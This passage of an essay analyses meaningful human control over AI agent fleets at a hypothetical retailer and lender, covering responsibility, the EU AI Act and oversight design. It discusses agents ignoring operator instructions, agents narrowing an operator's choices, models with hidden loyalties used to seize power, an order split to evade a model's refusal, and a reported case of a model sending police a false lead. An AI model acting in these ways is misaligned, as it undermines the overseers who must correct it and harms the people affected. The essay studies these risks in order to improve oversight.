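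Two difficulties remain even if the agents do well. The first is that they may be responding to someone else's reasons rather than the operator's. If the model's developer trained it to be patient with ill people, the retailer's agents will be patient whatever the operator thinks. The customer benefits, but the operator's control has little to do with it. Baum and colleagues discuss a related worry from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, that responding to reasons anyone would have does not put a system under any particular person's control. They reply that the agenda contains the reasons that go with the person's role. This works for commitments that the operator writes down and could change, but less well for dispositions the model acquired in training.

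The other difficulty is that reasons may not settle the case. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory has neglected situations in which the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour no single action. For example, a customer of twenty years has probably broken her own kettle. Generosity favours paying her, fairness to other customers favours refusing, and a sensible person could do either. The choice hardly matters when one clerk makes it once, but if 4% of the retailer's complaints are this evenly balanced and the agents always refuse, they turn away 200 people a day under a policy that nobody chose. The operator can find such cases by looking for complaints on which experienced clerks disagree, and should then decide the policy himself.

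Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim, because the operator can put reasons into words and agents can apply them to cases he never foresaw. But it still holds for any reason when he has no evidence that the agents respond to it. In an ordinary company, such reasons might include most of what customers care about, because nobody has tested whether the agents respond to them.

### Control by an organisation

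Another objection is that the operator does lack control over single cases, but that this doesn't matter because several people may together have the control that none of them has alone. At the retailer, a lawyer wrote the refund policy, engineers know where the model tends to fail, clerks decide the escalated cases and the operator sets the limits. On this view, premise 1 is wrong because it assumes that one person must have control.

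This is persuasive for tracking. The fleet's conduct can respond to the lawyer's reasons in one respect and the operator's in another. Kozlovski notes that the theory treats the people, rules and institutions around a machine as part of the system.

Tracing is harder to satisfy. In the weapons example, the programmers and commanders had all the right knowledge between them, but that was not enough. At the retailer, the engineers may know that the model misreads letters in Polish and assume that the operator has allowed for it, while the operator knows he is answerable for refusals and assumes that the model can read Polish. To meet the condition, the company has to ensure that one person knows both things, for instance by requiring the engineers to give the operator a list of known failures before each release and having him explain, in his own words, what he will do about each.

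Baum and colleagues say that their account does not yet cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with each other, or an institution in charge instead of a person. A fleet normally involves at least one of these. The organisational objection shows that a company can have more control than its operator, and what the company must arrange, but nobody has worked out in detail when a group's control is good enough.

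The sceptic's conclusion holds for a narrower set of cases. An operator lacks meaningful control over a case when something important about it appears in no setting or instruction, no test shows that agents respond to that factor, and no person will look at the case unless the customer insists. Companies can reduce the number of such cases, but there is very little data on how many there are now, and in which uses.

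### An operator whose settings change nothing

An operator can appear to control a fleet without doing so. He might rewrite the refund instruction every month while the fleet keeps refusing the same customers, because behavior learned in training outweighs the new wording. He has the title, the password and a record of regular decisions, but tracking fails completely because the fleet would act the same way if his reasons were different.

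But a setting that has made no difference so far may still be useful. If the fleet pays about $60,000 a day, raising the cap from $90,000 to $100,000 has no visible effect, but either cap would limit the loss if a fault led the agents to attempt $1 million in payments in a day. The operator can test a cap by submitting excessive payments in a test system. He can test an instruction by giving agents the new wording for a random 500 complaints and the old wording for another 500. If the decisions differ no more than chance would explain, the instruction has no effect, and he should not count it as a form of control.

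Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and inspection schedules could become theatre of this kind, which satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. They claim only that their method makes the pretence easier to identify, which is fair if somebody compares the documents with what the agents do.

### An operator who cannot afford to stop

Another operator has a stop that works perfectly, but he never uses it. If an 11-day stop costs $20 in lost business for each of the 55,000 customers left waiting, or $1.1 million in all, an operator who considers only money will let any smaller harm continue. Like the agoraphobic, he can see a good reason to act but won't act on it unless it is enormous.

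Meaningful control seems best treated as a matter of degree. Fischer and Ravizza asked for responsiveness across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, and how disruptive it is to stop the agents determines how broad that range is. An operator whose only option is to stop everything for 11 days can respond to a catastrophe, but would need a less disruptive option, such as pausing one type of refund, to respond to a suspicion.

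Competition can raise this cost. Suppose human staff would handle the retailer's complaints for $12,500 a day and the fleet does it for $2,500. In the first year the company saves about $3.65 million, and it could still go back to human staff by giving up that saving. Then its rivals adopt fleets and cut their prices, and the retailer has to match them. If its annual profit is now $3 million, going back to human staff would mean a loss of $650,000 a year. The operator still has the formal power to end the arrangement, but the company would not survive for long if he used it. Each firm's decisions were reasonable, and none of them chose to make the whole industry unable to go back to human staff.

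Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a similar pressure in war, where the advantage of reacting faster than the enemy may affect how much human judgement commanders consider acceptable. The pressure is probably stronger in war because reacting slowly can lead to defeat within a day, whereas a retailer would lose customers over months.

A firm can stop its systems even under competitive pressure. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026, when its rivals had every reason to continue. But OpenAI was very rich and had just been publicly embarrassed, so its short pause is little evidence that a firm with thin margins would stop over a harm nobody has noticed. Partial stops and stand-by clerks would make stopping cheaper for such a firm, but competitors that do without them save money, so firms may not maintain them unless a regulator or a large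 customer requires everyone to.

### An operator who tunes without understanding

Some operators get good results by trial and error. One finds that adding "take your time" to the instruction reduces reopened complaints from 5% to 3%, but doesn't know why. The agents may be investigating more carefully, or they may be writing letters so long that customers give up. The agents' conduct changes when he changes the wording, but tracing requires him to understand what the system can do.

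Kozlovski points out that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a person needs to know only how a system typically behaves or must have expert knowledge of its inner workings. If expert knowledge were required, hardly anyone would be in control of a language model, not even its developers. That requirement is also stricter than what we ask elsewhere, since doctors prescribed aspirin sensibly for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

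Manheim and Homewood offer a more useful standard. They say an overseer should understand, among other things, a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. The operator could test the last of these by writing down, for ten proposed changes, whether each will raise or lower wrongful refusals, and then trying each on a few hundred complaints. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. An operator who does that well understands the fleet in the way that running it requires, even if he knows little about neural networks. One who gets five right has done no better than guessing, so any success so far has been luck, and he should not change several settings at once.

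An operator has to keep meeting the standard as conditions change. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experts rely too much on AI when they work just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses a new language. They also warn that people who learn a task with AI from the start may never acquire the skill to judge the AI's work. An operator who has never personally handled a complaint may predict the totals correctly but fail to recognise a cruel letter.

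### An operator whose options all come from agents

The last operator understands the fleet, can stop it without unacceptable losses, and sees his choices take effect. But each quarter he only chooses among three plans that agents wrote.

Ashby's measure gives a rough idea of how much of the choosing the operator does. If the agents considered a thousand possible plans, picking one takes about 10 bits of selection. Choosing among the final three takes 1.6 bits, so the agents did the other 8.4. But the measure counts all differences between plans equally, and some matter more than others. If the three plans differ in how the company treats doubtful claims, he is deciding the most important thing. He is deciding almost nothing if they all refuse the same people and differ only in the tone of the letters. He can't tell from the three plans alone whether the agents have already settled the important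 choice.

This situation resembles a well-known philosophical example in which a captain tells Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, or the captain will shoot them all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, because he created the choice. At the retailer, there may be no such person. The agents drew up the options, and they may have left out the best one simply because they tend to propose what past operators accepted.

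Such an operator may feel more in control than he is. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. They also cite work in which users preferred and trusted models more when the models agreed with them. The operator would therefore find it very easy to like three polished plans that reflect what he said last quarter.

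He can regain some control over which plans are considered with little effort. Before he sees any plans, he can write down what a good one must achieve and whom it must not harm. He can ask a clerk who handles complaints to draft a fourth plan without the agents' help, and he can read five of the discarded plans, chosen at random. If the clerk's plan regularly includes something he wants that the agents never proposed, then the agents have been deciding more than he has by choosing which plans to list.

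## Who answers for the fleet, and who checks the operator

If a plan harms someone, the victim's lawyer will start with the operator who signed it, even if he only picked it from three that agents had written and feels that he decided very little. How much blame he deserves depends on what he could have known and changed, and on who gave the agents their powers.

### A harm nobody foresaw

Suppose the retailer's operator approves an exploration budget of 2%, which lets agents try new ways of tracing parcels in 100 cases a day. One agent writes to a customer's previous address to ask whether her parcel went there, and gives her current address in the letter. The violent husband she left opens it. Nobody at the retailer had imagined that an agent would do this.

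The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, blaming either seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm they do.

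The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that blame will fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control. Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver watched a television show on her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to keep her attention on the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. She was at fault, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely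 needs intervention, and Uber had given her that job.

In the retailer's case, Matthias's argument works only if responsibility requires someone to have foreseen the letter itself. Common-law courts generally require only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the risk a company takes by deploying the agent. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

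Sending someone's address to the wrong person is one of the most ordinary harms a company with customer records can cause. Whoever let the agents devise their own methods, read old addresses and write to anyone accepted that risk. Responsibility for the harm can therefore rest on the decision to deploy the agents on those terms, much as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash rests on his decision to drink.

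But the operator may not have made that decision. If he could have restricted letters to the customer who complained but didn't think to, he shares the responsibility. If engineers set the permissions, the directors turned down his request for a restriction, and his only task was to choose a percentage, he is the crumple zone. His signature approving 100 trials a day doesn't show that he had any say in what an agent could do in one of them.

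Some of the gap remains because a company could take every reasonable precaution and still harm someone, in which case nobody deserves blame. The victim could still get compensation if the law made the company pay regardless of fault, which lawyers call strict liability. Blycha and colleagues regard it as an open question whether deployers should face strict liability, and warn that firms could not manage or insure the risk without better ways to trace agents' acts to a legal person. They have an interest in the answer because they propose their own system for doing this.

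In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A much larger case began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case may show how much care a court expects from an AI developer, though perhaps not from a retailer that rents a model.

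### What the EU's AI Act asks of people

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring (Annex III). According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking about them preliminary. The retailer's complaints fleet is probably not high-risk, but the fleet that decides on 10,000 loan applications a day probably is, because it judges people's creditworthiness.

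The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. A lender that builds its own agents on a rented model would probably be both. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

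| What the overseer must be able to do | An example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that agents misjudge people with little credit history |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Notice that she has agreed with the last 500 refusals |
| Interpret its output correctly | Tell a refusal for low income from one for a missing document |
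| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant a loan that the agents refused |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Halt new offers and still pay out the loans already agreed |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so in practice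 those rules may matter more to it than Article 26.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other law applies in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that companies must comply with several regulations at once, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which already lets people ask for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions.

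Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that these duties fit agents poorly. In their reading, a provider must design and describe oversight measures, but nothing clearly obliges the deployer to implement them. If they are right, the company closest to the agents has the lightest duty. Their reading is open to dispute, though, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and refers to their "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

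Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a stop button will do what the Act expects. An automatic one works only if someone has listed the events that should trigger it, and there may be no safe state to return to after an irreversible action. The point about triggers applies less to a person, who can press the button for a reason nobody listed. They are more convincing about what they call the many-hands problem, in which no single participant knows enough to manage the whole risk. Many agents depend on tools from companies that the Act treats as neither model providers nor system providers. If a faulty address service had given the retailer's agent the wrong house, the service's maker might owe the retailer only what their contract says.

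### Whether settings count as oversight

The lender's operator sets an approval threshold, an exploration budget and a cap on lending, and reads totals. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output. This arrangement does not seem to meet that requirement, because someone who can only move a threshold cannot grant a loan to an individual applicant.

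Other parts of the Act favour the operator. It requires people to be able to override an output, but not to examine every one. It requires case-by-case approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The legislators evidently could have required such approval for other uses and chose not to. Article 14 also says that oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act's recitals explain its purpose, and one of them, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, refers to operational constraints that the system itself can't override. A spending cap that the payment system enforces fits that description well.

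Baum and colleagues argue that oversight exercised in advance, through their written agenda and later review, is compatible with Article 14. In their account, an inspectable record of what the agents did helps fulfil the duty to understand and monitor them, and a clear statement of reasons helps people fulfil the duty to interpret the output correctly. This is persuasive for those two duties. Reversing a particular decision requires something more, because improving the agenda next month does not change a loan refusal made this month.

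Sending every agent action to a human reviewer would not be a safe alternative. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* likewise reads the article as requiring a person who can override, not merely one who is present. It cites draft Commission guidelines on a related question, which say that a company can't escape the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output.

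Settings alone therefore probably fall short, but adding a working way to reopen any single case would probably be enough. Suppose the lender's agents refuse 4,000 applicants a day and 5% of them ask for a human review. At 15 minutes each, the 200 reviews take 50 hours a day, or six to seven full-time staff. The lender would also need to let those staff open cases that nobody has appealed, since people who don't know a refusal was wrong won't contest it. All of this is a prediction, because no court has yet had to apply the text to a fleet.

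Whether authorities catch ineffective oversight will depend largely on how they test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the lender's staff have an override button. An experiment could mix 100 wrongful refusals into their ordinary cases and count how many they reverse. The lender would pass the checklist even if its staff reversed only four of them.

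### When a human requirement protects a bad system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues against relying on human oversight requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

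Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell which is which. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a tool it would otherwise find hard to defend by saying that a caseworker will catch the mistakes. When the caseworker misses one, the agency and the vendor can blame her, so a rule meant to protect the public can create moral crumple zones.

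His alternative, institutional oversight, moves the burden from the caseworker to the institution, which has months rather than minutes. The process has two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. Then the public reviews the justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

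The EDPS similarly warns organisations not to use oversight as a safety net for defective systems or as a way to deflect accountability. One of its examples is a Polish employment service whose software sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The EDPS also cites the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending decisions.

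The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs a means to intervene, enough information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. A fleet operator could meet all four for the rules he sets and still lack enough information about nearly every individual case. The EDPS accepts that oversight can happen at several stages, including before deployment, but it concentrates on real-time oversight, which it considers potentially the most consequential because the person can still act before an output takes effect. Its practical advice, such as allowing enough time and protecting people who overrule the system, is about staff who see individual cases, so it suits the lender's reviewers better than the person who sets the threshold.

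Green's approach suits that person better, because it examines choices that apply to every case before anyone makes them. But it does not transfer easily to a private company, which has no voters. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers, including those that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must carry out before they start. The lender would have to name the groups likely to be affected, the harms they might suffer and how they can complain, and notify an authority of the results. The authority does not have to approve them, so the Act includes something like the first of Green's stages for a lender, but not the second. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an assessment done once, or at intervals, can miss changes in how agents behave.

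### Guidance that gives up approving every action

Newer guidance is based on the premise that no one can approve every action. In its model governance framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. The four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that users set themselves. At the retailer, these might be, respectively, closing an account, deleting a customer's records, sending a refund to an address that has already had ten, and anything covered by the operator's own $100 rule.

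In May 2026 Singapore also convened researchers, AI developers and government institutes to agree on practices for managing agents. Their principle on human oversight combines approval at defined points with live monitoring, batch review and help from AI. How much people intervene should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and organisations can require fewer approvals as agents prove reliable.

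This guidance is more useful to a fleet operator than Article 14 because it helps him decide which actions need a person, while the article covers what that person must be able to do. But it binds nobody by itself, and "prove reliable" is hard to satisfy for the actions where mistakes matter most. The retailer's agents propose about three account closures a day, so 1,000 closures would take eleven months. Even if none were mistaken, the operator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% are wrong, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. He can relax approval of parcel traces within days on far better evidence, but should perhaps never relax it for closures.

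### An operator with too much control

Giving the operator more control creates another danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse, and that AI systems able to do their work would remove that need. They worry about AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties built into it, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

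They are writing about governments and leading AI companies, with systems more capable than a complaints fleet. Their argument is a forecast, and no one has yet seized a country this way. But part of the mechanism already works on a small scale. Suppose a manager at the retailer wants staff to refuse valid claims from elderly customers, who seldom appeal. If each of 52 clerks has an independent 5% chance of refusing or reporting the order, there is a 93% chance that at least one will. If 5,000 agents run on the same model with the same instruction, they will probably all refuse or all obey. If the model has the same 5% chance of refusing, the manager succeeds 95% of the time, however many agents there are.

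The comparison makes people look more independent than they are, since they seldom decide independently of their colleagues. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system produced debt notices for welfare recipients, and staff were formally responsible for checking them. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A model that reliably refused such orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened workforce. But a manager can often switch models in an afternoon, while replacing 52 clerks that quickly would be noticed.

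Improving what philosophers call meaningful control would not help here, because the more closely agents respond to the operator's reasons, the more it matters what those reasons are.

### Dividing the operator's power

One check is to give different people authority over objectives and limits. European trading rules already require a risk function independent of the traders. At the retailer, the operator could set the refund objective while a finance officer controls the daily cap, so that neither could loosen both. Either of them should be able to lower a limit or halt the fleet alone, because a stop must be quick, but raising a limit or restarting the fleet should require both to agree. This protects little if one director can dismiss them both, so the board should hold that power.

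The company could also log every change to the fleet's settings, with the old value, the new one, the reason and the name of whoever made it, in a record that the operator can't edit. The six months of logs that the AI Act requires may not be enough, because they cover what the system generates and might leave out a change to its instructions. Rewording an instruction can matter more than changing any number. One added sentence, such as "be firm with customers who have complained before", could shut out hundreds of people. After each change, the company could repeat its monthly test on old complaints and store the difference in outcomes with the new wording. A reviewer should also compare the current settings with those of a year ago, since twenty changes that each look harmless can add up to a large one.

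Auditors from outside the company can check both the log and the cases. They should choose the cases themselves and test a copy of the agents for undocumented instructions or loyalties. Davidson and colleagues want such audits for AI developers, because an engineer could hide a loyalty in a model that thousands of companies then rent.

Public authorities have limited capacity for such work. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its tasks, while METR had 30 for evaluating agentic risks alone. METR offered technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while the AI Office offered $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles. The Act does not let individuals sue under it, although they can complain to an authority or use other laws. A private auditor may have the expertise, but the company it audits usually pays its fee.

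The remaining check is an agent that refuses clearly unlawful instructions. The developer has to build this refusal into the model, because an operator who could switch it off would do so when it was needed. The operator could still look for a model that would comply, or split the order into parts that look harmless, such as having one agent list customers over 80 and another write letters that call the decision final. The company can make both harder by requiring a second person to approve a change of model, and by sending every refusal to its legal department as well as the operator.

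Agents should probably not go further and contact outsiders themselves, given that an Anthropic model has already sent the police a false lead in a murder case. The list of orders to refuse should also be short, because an agent that refused every instruction that might be illegal would be setting policy in place of the company. Whoever writes that list gains power over every fleet that runs on the model, so the developer's staff need a second signature and an outside auditor as much as the retailer's operator does.
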